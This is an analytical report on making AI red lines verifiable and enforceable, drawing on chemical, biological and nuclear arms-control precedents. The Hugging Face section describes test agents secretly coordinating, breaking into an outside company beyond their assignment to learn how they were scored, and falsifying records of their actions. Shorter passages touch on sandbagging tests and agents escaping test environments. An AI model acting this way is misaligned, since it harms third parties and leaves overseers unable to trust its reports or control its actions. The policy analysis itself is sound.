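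The rule's wording on quantities makes it much easier to apply, because an inspector can weigh a laboratory's stock of nerve agent but can't see what the laboratory intends to do with it. A few grams would be plausible for testing antidotes, while a tonne would be far more than that work needs.

The convention also lists chemicals in three schedules. According to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), Schedule 1 covers toxic chemicals that have little or no peaceful purpose and that states developed or used mainly as weapons. The other two cover chemicals with more civilian uses. States declare the plants that make or handle listed chemicals above set amounts, and the OPCW inspects about 240 of these industrial sites in a normal year. The schedules mainly determine where inspectors go. Because the convention bans chemicals according to their purpose, a state can't escape the ban by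 inventing a new poison. The Novichok nerve agents were on no schedule when somebody used one in Salisbury in 2018, but the convention already banned them as weapons. Member states added them to Schedule 1 the following year.

When inspectors take samples, they can send them to independent laboratories that must keep passing proficiency tests to stay in the network. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection at any site, declared or not. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote to stop it. MIRI's draft AI treaty would instead require its council to approve each such inspection by consensus.

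But no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources, and would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing. The right to request an inspection may still deter some cheating, but there is little evidence either way because no state has used it.

The routine system has a better record. According to *Information About the Convention*, from India's treaty authority, NACWC, states with chemical weapons had ten years to destroy them and could extend the deadline by up to five years, to 2012. The United States finished last, in July 2023, more than 11 years late. By then inspectors had verified the destruction of over 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents.

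Undeclared weapons are a harder problem. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and gave them up, but investigators later concluded that its forces had used sarin again in 2017. They also found that Syrian forces had dropped chlorine, which is on none of the treaty's schedules and which Syria could legally keep for treating water. The rule about purpose made the chlorine attacks illegal, and the laboratories helped to prove what had happened, but neither prevented the attacks.

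### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, uses a very similar test. States may not develop or keep germs or toxins in types or quantities that can't be justified by peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines. But the convention has no inspectorate and no lists of agents. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

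The Soviet government signed the convention in 1972 and began a large expansion of its biological weapons programme soon afterwards. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes and drug factories. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases.

In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, which killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible because anthrax also occurs naturally in livestock. American researchers were first able to visit the city in 1992, when they began to map where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The leak had left good evidence, but outsiders couldn't collect it for 13 years.

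Insiders did more than any instrument to expose the Soviet biological weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. British and American experts visited several sites in 1991, where their hosts misled them, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme the following year. Ken Alibek, the deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans had a secret programme too, until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found none. Inspections can therefore also convince an honest state's rivals that they have no need to cheat. American and Chinese officials could need the same reassurance if each side suspects the other of hiding a superintelligence project.

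Inspectors can also learn less from quantities in biology than in chemistry. A legal research sample of bacteria can grow into a weapon-sized batch within days, and a fermenter that makes vaccine can make anthrax. Governments spent more than six years negotiating a system of declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Its officials argued that the system would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. AI companies could raise both objections to inspections of their models.

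### An explosion that nobody defined

Article I of the nuclear test ban, reprinted in NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". American negotiators decided at the outset that a technical definition was unnecessary and would probably cause problems, according to the US State Department analysis in FAS's *Article I*. *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten, 2026) explains that negotiators instead agreed that the words forbid any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, in which each round of splitting atoms sets off a bigger one. Laboratories may still use ordinary explosives to compress plutonium, as long as any chain reaction dies out.

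Governments took some time to agree that the limit on nuclear test yields should be zero. The Acronym Institute recounts that the Clinton administration at first counted yields of up to 1.8 kilograms of explosive as "zero", to allow a type of safety test. In 1995 the Pentagon pushed for a limit of 500 tons, but that August France and then the United States gave up such exceptions. A limit of zero avoided arguments over whether a test had yielded 490 tons or 510, but it also banned explosions far too small to detect reliably from a distance.

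Negotiators also considered banning preparations for a nuclear test, but rejected the idea as unnecessary, too hard to define and too costly to verify. A state may therefore legally dig a tunnel for a test. Negotiators could limit the ban to the explosion itself because one illegal test would be a serious breach but not in itself a catastrophe. AI bans, by contrast, regulate precursors, out of fear that the first superintelligence could be impossible to stop.

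The nuclear test ban relies on a worldwide network that will have 337 monitoring stations and laboratories when complete. Its sensors pick up vibrations in the ground, sound in the air and oceans, and radioactive material. Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty's organisation, says the network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb (*Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, 2026). It detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. The treaty doesn't specify how small an explosion the network must be able to detect (FAS, *Article IV*).

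### What happened on 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 a senior American official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of secretly testing a nuclear device on 22 June 2020. He said the Chinese military had hidden the test by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity to weaken the shock wave. The Chinese government called the accusation groundless.

Floyd responded the same day that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. A Chinese ambassador in Vienna cited this response to rebut the accusation, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). But on 17 February Floyd (2026) added that the network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. They were far below 500 tonnes, so nobody could confidently determine their cause from these data alone. The first statement therefore didn't clear China. Similarly,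 an AI model may still have an ability that a test didn't find if the test was too weak to reveal it.

Other evidence is also inconclusive. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports that the Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a small signal with some features of an explosion. But an earthquake can look the same, especially when only one good station records it, and NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. Decoupling in rock can make a test look 20 to 40 times smaller, so a 300-ton explosion might register as 8 to 15 tons. Near a known test site, seismologists can sometimes detect explosions of only a few tons by comparing signals with those from past tests.

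The U.S. accusation also calls for caution. The State Department's April 2025 compliance report didn't mention the alleged test, which had taken place nearly five years earlier, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*. By the time DiNanno spoke, President Trump had said that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

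Inspectors with drills and radiation detectors might settle such a case, but the treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force. That requires nine more countries to ratify it, including the United States, China, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries rehearsed an inspection in Namibia, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). They searched for evidence that colleagues had planted, because no country suspected of a test has to let inspectors in.

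As of September 2026, the Trump administration had taken no active steps that year to resume explosive nuclear tests, according to Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). On September 30, the United States set off an underground chemical explosion. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reported that the aim was to get better at detecting small nuclear explosions. Rusten supports a simpler remedy, proposed by an American official in 2023, under which the nuclear powers would place neutron detectors at one another's test sites. The detectors would measure whether a test had produced a self-sustaining chain reaction, which the ban forbids.

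The gap below 500 tonnes is a real but limited weakness. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies, which found that tests under 100 tons could help with safety checks and simple low-yield weapons, while larger tests are needed to improve more advanced designs. A country that cheats with only small tests therefore learns less, and this will still be true in 30 years. In contrast, what developers can achieve under a fixed limit on training compute can change over time.

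### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva about 13 years ago and still haven't agreed on a definition. People commonly describe them as weapons that, once switched on, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) shows how much diplomats can disagree about this wording.

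India, Japan and Singapore want the definition to cover only weapons that do all three things, since a broader one might include ordinary guided missiles. Britain and Switzerland are among the states that would leave out "identify", because a weapon that selects a target has already identified it. Diplomats also disagree about "lethal", a word in the official title of the talks. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep it in the definition, but most states argued that the word could exempt weapons that only injure people or destroy property.

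In 2023 the chair of the talks tried to draft a rule that could work without a perfect definition. It would have forbidden weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and control as the laws of war require. Governments reduced this to a rule that everyone could accept because it forbade nothing new. The rule, which Boulanin calls "rather tautological" in *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, was that nobody may use weapons that cannot be used lawfully.

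On 21 November 2026 the governments agreed to start developing international rules, with a deadline of 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they did not commit to making the rules binding. The talks take place under a convention that 128 countries have ratified. It works by consensus, so any of those countries can block an agreement.

Writing a definition probably takes less than thirteen years. Bruun and colleagues argue that the disputes over wording reflect deeper disagreements about which weapons a future agreement should cover. Russia and the United States want fewer limits on developing such weapons, and better wording wouldn't change that. The nuclear negotiators finished in under three years, without a definition, after the main nuclear powers had decided to stop testing. They also had a physical fact to agree on, which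 is that a chain reaction either sustains itself or dies out. Drafters of a ban on superintelligence have no similar physical fact, and the countries with the leading developers have the most reason to prefer a narrow definition.

### Four things that made bans checkable

Where weapons bans have worked, inspectors have relied on physical traces, lists that governments can amend, routine declarations and a right to inspect. Each of these has some equivalent for AI, but most of the equivalents are weaker.

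| What inspectors use | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Nuclear tests | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A physical trace | Residues that laboratories can identify | Weak, because natural outbreaks can look similar | Shock waves, sound and radioactive material | Data centres and their power use, but nothing from the ability itself |
| An amendable list | Three schedules of chemicals | None | None needed | Compute limits and precursor skills, mostly in draft laws and treaties |
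| Routine declarations | Stockpiles and chemical plants | Yearly reports that many states don't file | Little needed, since sensors report continuously | Some national duties to report large models |
| A right to inspect | Yes, though states have avoided challenge inspections | No | Only once the treaty is in force | No international right |

A large training run leaves a physical trace. A site with 100,000 advanced chips needs well over 100 megawatts, about as much as a small city, so it is hard to hide from satellites and power companies. But an electricity meter can show only that the chips are busy, not whether they are training a dangerous model or answering millions of harmless questions. A nuclear test ban is easier to verify in this respect, because a seismometer records the forbidden explosion itself.

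Drafters could more easily copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's combination of a broad rule and specific lists. A broad clause, such as the Beijing red line on weapons, would define what is forbidden. A separate list of training methods, compute levels and test results would determine which developers inspectors visit, and experts could amend it without reopening the treaty. Developers would gain little by finding a gap in the list, because the broad clause would still apply. Imperfect definitions would also do less harm, since errors in the list would only occasionally send inspectors to the wrong place.

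But the list would have to change much faster than the chemical one. States first added chemicals to the convention's schedules 22 years after it took effect, while a single model release can take AI from below a warning line to above a red line. A skill such as hacking is also harder to identify than a listed chemical, because it has no molecular structure to match.

AI companies could make declarations fairly easily, because they know how many chips they have and roughly how much computation each training run used. Even a false declaration can be useful, because it gives inspectors something to check. Syria had to amend its chemical weapons declaration repeatedly after samples and interviews revealed omissions. Inspectors could similarly compare a company's declared chips with sales records. They would struggle to check declarations of models this way, because an undeclared model may leave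 no physical trace where it was trained.

The value of an inspection depends on what the inspectors can see and how well they can interpret it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host cover sensitive equipment and papers if it makes a reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way. AI companies would need a similar arrangement to protect their methods, but METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that the most sensitive evidence may also be the most informative. The proficiency tests are a better example to follow. An international body could send evaluators a model with a hidden ability that the body already knows about, and accredit only the teams that find it. AISI already runs similar exercises to study sandbagging, and their mixed results suggest that many teams would fail at first.

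### Copies and chips

The best argument against applying these precedents to AI is that software is easy to copy and nobody can tell from the outside what it can do. Inspectors who watched a furnace burn a tonne of mustard gas knew that it had been destroyed, but if they watched a company delete a model, another copy could still exist on a portable drive. A model's score can also change depending on who tests it, whereas any competent laboratory will get the same result from a sample of nerve agent.

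AI resembles biological weapons more than chemical ones because a small sample is enough to start from, and the same equipment and knowledge have peaceful uses. Software is even harder to control than anthrax, since anyone who steals bacteria still has to grow them and turn them into a form that can be spread.

The best reply is that training a new frontier model takes scarce chips that governments could trace, which makes it more like enriching uranium than growing bacteria. Nuclear inspectors have relied on a similar bottleneck for decades by tracking nuclear material and the plants that could turn it into a bomb.

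The reply is convincing for new models that need very large training runs, but much less so for existing models or future ones that developers can train on a few hundred chips. Governments that want a verifiable ban would therefore have to put most of their inspectors where the chips are, before training finishes. Once the weights have spread, governments would have little more to rely on than the outsiders who suspected Biopreparat and learned the truth mainly because some of its scientists talked.

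## Responding when a line is crossed

Even a clear, closely monitored rule can fail if nobody has decided what to do when someone breaks it. Enforcers have to settle in advance who may declare a breach, what evidence they need, and which consequences follow without further debate.

The organisers of large drug trials often settle all three before the first patient is treated. They appoint an independent committee to review the results as they arrive, and write down how big a difference in deaths would justify stopping early. If the difference gets that big, the committee recommends stopping. The company can't easily complain that the threshold was too strict, because it agreed to it before it knew how well its drug would do.

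The Beijing red lines don't answer any of these questions, and the Global Call leaves them to negotiators. The British and American superintelligence bills specify penalties, but neither is law. However, in 2026 AI companies reached or arguably crossed several lines set out in writing beforehand, which provides some evidence of what happens in practice.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI started a test of hacking skills in which tens of thousands of AI agents were supposed to work in isolation. Some accidentally received impossible tasks and began looking for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found an unsanctioned way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform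 where people share AI models and datasets. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, and they joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assignment.

The intrusion lasted about two and a half days and reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own test, KQED reported.

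Three of the five Beijing lines are relevant. The cyberattack line requires that agents act on their own, and these clearly did. They also acted against a real company, which a test on a simulated network could not have shown. But the line covers only serious harm, and the known damage was modest, so the case for a breach depends on what else the agents could have done once inside. It also depends on what counts as a "system". Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached milestones together that none could have reached alone. If each agent is a separate system, perhaps none crossed the line, even though the group did.

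The power-seeking line fits better. It forbids actions that "unduly" increase a system's power, and using stolen credentials against another company is hard to call ordinary competence. The deception line fits less well. The agents looked for ways to falsify records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts investigators evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small-scale. That falls short of "consistently" misleading anyone, and the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than OpenAI's staff. The falsification is still worrying because investigators rely on the same transcripts.

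Nobody had the authority to rule on any of this. IDAIS has no tribunal. The investigators, two from METR and one from the research group Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI and could describe what the agents did, but OpenAI had invited them and set their terms. It chose the dates they would cover and could redact anything that wasn't public. The investigation excluded the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure, earlier incidents in training and the company's planned remedies.

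Within those limits, OpenAI was generous, handing over more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and twice inviting the team back to fill gaps in the evidence. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but they acknowledge that while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, they kept in mind that it might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. Air crash investigators don't have to consider this, because an airline can't refuse an investigation. In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, one reader proposed that the law should similarly force AI companies to admit investigators after a sufficiently severe incident.

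METR has also asked for deeper inquiries, in which investigators would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies deal with the cause (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). METR accepts that this could take months, and suggests that narrower investigations could establish the basic facts sooner.

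### A lawsuit about something else

American state officials had legal powers that METR lacked. On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent OpenAI a letter on behalf of several states. Alabama issued a subpoena later that month (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November, almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack.

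When Bonta cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that required security commitments from the company, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). His lawsuit alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance. A court will therefore consider whether OpenAI misled or endangered the public, rather than whether its agents crossed a red line.

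Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's own technical report gives him some support. It describes several earlier signs that models were breaking out of their test environments, which the company missed or failed to act on, according to Axios (2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

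The size of the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. California wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If the court counted 80 incidents once each, the total would be $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If it counted a million misled users, the total would be $5 billion. Bonta also wants a judge to order the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. Those orders could matter more than the penalty, but they would come long after the alleged violations took place.

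### Anthropic meets its own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy, most recently *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI development. The company had decided in advance that it would judge for itself whether it had met this threshold. On 10 November 2026, it told prospective investors in an amended prospectus that it had.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out the definition. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects its models to improve as much in one year as they would in two at the baseline pace. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend would bring even greater acceleration if it continued. (A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold, but the company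 says its newest model isn't close.)

Anthropic based its decision on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in its current models. Including expectations is good drafting because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it is over, so a company that waited for proof would always act late. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than measurements, and Anthropic's redactions kept its forecasts for future models, among other material, out of METR's public assessment.

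METR's own estimate is close to the line. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind this:

| Measure | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's capability index since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times |
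| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same comparison with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% |

The uncertainty is too large to tell whether the true acceleration is slightly above or slightly below a factor of two. Anthropic's August risk report put it below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes a less certain statement from the private version: "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

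METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, later concluded from the policy and METR's full assessment that the company had already crossed it. If the models had crossed it by mid-July, Anthropic declared the crossing almost four months late, which is longer than METR's latest estimate of how long models' time horizons take to double.

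The policy doesn't require Anthropic to stop. According to Zinner, the company plans to record all critical AI development work and have AI search the records for threats from employees or from the AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, more systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended, and internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than all its public bug-bounty participants combined. Its risk reports would describe progress, and outsiders would review them. The policy has more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

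Anthropic's original 2023 policy was stricter, promising to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry and dropped the unilateral promise to pause. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company also changed the research threshold itself before the August report. Neither change proves bad faith. METR agreed with the company that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, so a pause at that point might have achieved little. But if a company can rewrite both the threshold and the consequences of crossing it, its commitment is only a plan, which is much weaker than a red line.

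### A month at "Critical"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework came closer to an automatic response. It sorts dangerous abilities into levels, the highest of which is "Critical". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the framework committed the company to pausing development of a model that reached this level. The April 2025 version allows the pause to end once OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself writes.

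On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules and slowed Astra's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The best part of this episode is that OpenAI acted because it couldn't show that the model was below the line, much as the Beijing scientists wanted.

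Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested smaller ones. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both Astra and the Hugging Face attack, in which Astra had played no part, so the slowdown can't be credited to the framework alone.

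OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release two days later, 27 days after the first warning. By then the company had isolated the model more strictly, encrypted its saved versions and added monitoring, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes. At launch the model helped with defensive work such as checking code for flaws but blocked requests to build tools for exploiting them. OpenAI planned to give trusted users wider access later, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

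These measures may have been adequate. AISI's later test on its hardest cyber range supported the rating, but it ran with the safeguards off, so it doesn't show how well they work. In this episode, the "Critical" rating led to a delay of a few weeks, and OpenAI, which had the most to gain from ending the delay, decided when to end it. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework by then. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) explains that models were reaching thresholds the company had mostly written in 2023.

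### A ban that is already law

The European Union's AI Act takes the decision away from companies. Article 5 has banned eight practices since 2 February 2025, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and systems that infer employees' emotions at work. Most of these bans apply to uses, so they don't require testing for hidden abilities.

The ban on manipulation shows how the Act defines harm. A system breaks it if four things are true:

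- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, someone makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban covers techniques that have this effect as well as those that aim at it, so the company doesn't have to intend any of this. Under the Act's preamble, significant harm means a sufficiently important effect on physical health, psychological health or financial interests, and it can build up over time. A chatbot that poses as a friend in trouble and talks a lonely pensioner out of her savings would therefore probably break the law, while one that tricks her into buying overpriced shoes probably wouldn't.

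"Significant" and "appreciably" are no more precise than the adverbs in the Beijing text, but someone has the job of interpreting them. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission told authorities to consider, among other things, how severe the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it is reversible. National market surveillance authorities investigate, anyone may complain to them, and companies can appeal to the courts. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). The British draft bill would allow fines of up to 10% of turnover.

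By the end of 2025, no authority had announced a fine for a prohibited practice. Authorities could not impose these fines until 2 August 2025, and many member states missed the deadline that day for naming the authorities responsible. Regulators have tended to use older laws. European data protection authorities had already fined the American company Clearview AI tens of millions of euros under privacy law for scraping images of people's faces, but struggled to collect the money. In January 2026, after the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people, the Commission opened a case under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

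Article 5 would not have helped with the Hugging Face attack either. None of the eight practices it bans is a cyberattack, and the Act generally exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market.

| Line | Who could declare a breach | Evidence | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing lines, after the Hugging Face attack | Nobody | Transcripts held by OpenAI, and the victim's own investigation | Nothing under the lines themselves; investigations and a lawsuit under state law |
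| Anthropic's research threshold | Anthropic | Internal data and forecasts, much of it unpublished | Plans for more monitoring, security work and reporting, with no required pause |
| OpenAI's Critical rating | OpenAI | Its own evaluations, which AISI later supported | A partial pause, new safeguards and release within a month |
| EU ban on manipulation | National authorities, subject to the courts | Proof of the technique, its effect and actual or likely harm | Fines and withdrawal are possible; no fine announced by the end of 2025 |

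### Redefining the line, or changing the law

The main reason to prepare a response in advance is that people tend to redefine a line once they reach it. A promise to stop is easy to make beforehand, but keeping it means idle chips, lost sales and a rival who catches up. Those who stand to lose can usually find wording in the rule to dispute.

The company cases mostly support this. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than nine months before it met the research threshold. OpenAI started rewriting its framework when a model reached the top of it. The companies made these revisions when they had most to gain from a lenient version, and no outsider had to agree. Some of the revisions may still be improvements, since thresholds from 2023 were bound to need work, and OpenAI says its new approach will go beyond the old one.

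Supporters of red lines can reply that a breach changes policy even when nobody has prepared for it, as long as there is a public record. The Hugging Face attack is good evidence for this. Several states began investigating within weeks, and Sanders and Casar used the attack to argue for their bill. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", and Anthropic endorsed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. A missed benchmark threshold would be unlikely to have the same effect.

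The reply is right about that attack, but its argument depends on the breach becoming public. Hugging Face was competent enough to catch the intruders and had good reason to disclose the attack. If California's figures are correct, there were more than 50 other incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed, and these could hardly have changed anyone's mind while the public didn't know about them. One of the investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. More capable agents might do more damage the first time, or leave less evidence.

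Political reactions are also slow. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra as soon as it announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating, because it had a rule requiring it to. California took almost four months to file a lawsuit that may last years. A prepared response is therefore useful even when the line is imperfect, though it would be much more useful if someone other than the developer could trigger it.

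Legislators could begin with a rule for cases where an AI system enters an outsider's computers without permission. The developer would have to stop that kind of test within a day, preserve the records and admit investigators it didn't choose. Either the developer or the victim could trigger the rule, without first establishing that the harm was "serious" or the system "superintelligent". There would be some false alarms, but a needless two-week halt would do fairly little damage, and OpenAI has already shown it can survive a halt of that length.

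## Deciding when a ban may be lifted

OpenAI decided for itself when its pause on Astra should end. The *Statement on Superintelligence* sets a harder test for lifting a ban on superintelligence. It requires "broad scientific consensus" that its development "will be done safely and controllably", as well as "strong public buy-in". Whoever ruled on these two conditions would control a very valuable permit, and developers would dispute their vague wording.

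### Consensus on what, and among whom

The words "will be done" require scientists to predict how developers will behave as well as how the machines will. Scientists could agree that a safe method exists and still expect a company in a hurry to skip parts of it. Read literally, the condition would then not be met if even one developer anywhere was expected to be careless. A narrower claim would be easier to judge, such as "this design, built by this company under these controls, has less than one chance in a million of escaping human control". If that claim were accepted, the project could go ahead while the ban still applied to everyone else. Choosing the acceptable probability would still be a political decision.

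The answer also depends on who is asked. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. When organisers put nearly the same question to the audience at a Harvard event, the median was about 50%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who attend such events are unusually likely to be worried. A comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* describes a similar problem with surveys of specialists. It says organisers invite people partly because they share certain ideas, give them memos arguing for those ideas, and then report what "leaders" believe.

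A survey of everyone who publishes on AI avoids that bias but includes many people who have never studied how to control an advanced system. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 111 AI experts fell into two camps, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. If the whole profession is split like this, whoever chooses the voters can largely determine the result. Company researchers know the newest models best, but they may own shares whose value depends on the result. A sensible rule would let them give evidence but not vote.

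### Three rules, one survey

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), the largest recent survey, analysed answers from 4,260 people who had posted AI papers online. Of these, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought that the risks are greater. The table applies three invented but plausible rules to these answers to show how much the decision to lift a ban depends on the share of researchers who must agree.

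| Rule for lifting the ban | What the survey found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least two thirds think the benefits match or outweigh the risks | 87% do | Lift |
| No more than 5% think the risks outweigh the benefits | 9% do | Keep |
| At least 90% agree that superintelligence will be developed safely and controllably | Nobody asked them | Keep, unless silence counts as agreement |

The first two rules use the same answers to the same question, but they give opposite results because one counts supporters and the other objectors. Only the third tests the Statement's own proposition, which matters since a researcher may well think that AI in general is worth its risks but that superintelligence would be reckless.

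A company that wanted the ban lifted would probably quote a different figure from the survey, that only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. The other 97% don't necessarily think superintelligence would be safe, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may still worry more about job losses that seem certain. Another 4% named alignment and control, so the size of the worried group also depends on how the answers were sorted.

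The survey is also dated. It appeared in March 2026, but respondents answered in June and July 2024, two years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The 4,260 respondents were about 4% of the people invited, and the rest may think differently. These limits don't make it a bad survey, because O'Donovan and colleagues wanted to learn about researchers' concerns, not to inform licensing decisions. They criticise surveys that ask experts for probabilities, which they say hide how uncertain and divided scientists are. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich has a related complaint about the 2023 survey, quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He doubts that most people who answer such questions analyse the risks carefully.

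Even an honest estimate of the probability of disaster doesn't determine how low that probability must be to count as safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that almost nobody would board a plane at those odds. A government could therefore find that most experts think disaster is unlikely and still have good reason to keep the ban.

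### Three possible judges

A body that reviews evidence would do better than a poll. The best-known model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. It assesses published research and states how certain its main findings are in defined terms, such as "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%. Governments then approve the summary line by line, which makes it hard for them to disown the result. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that a panel needs both scientific credibility and political legitimacy, and cites climate change as a field where balancing the two has helped governments act together.
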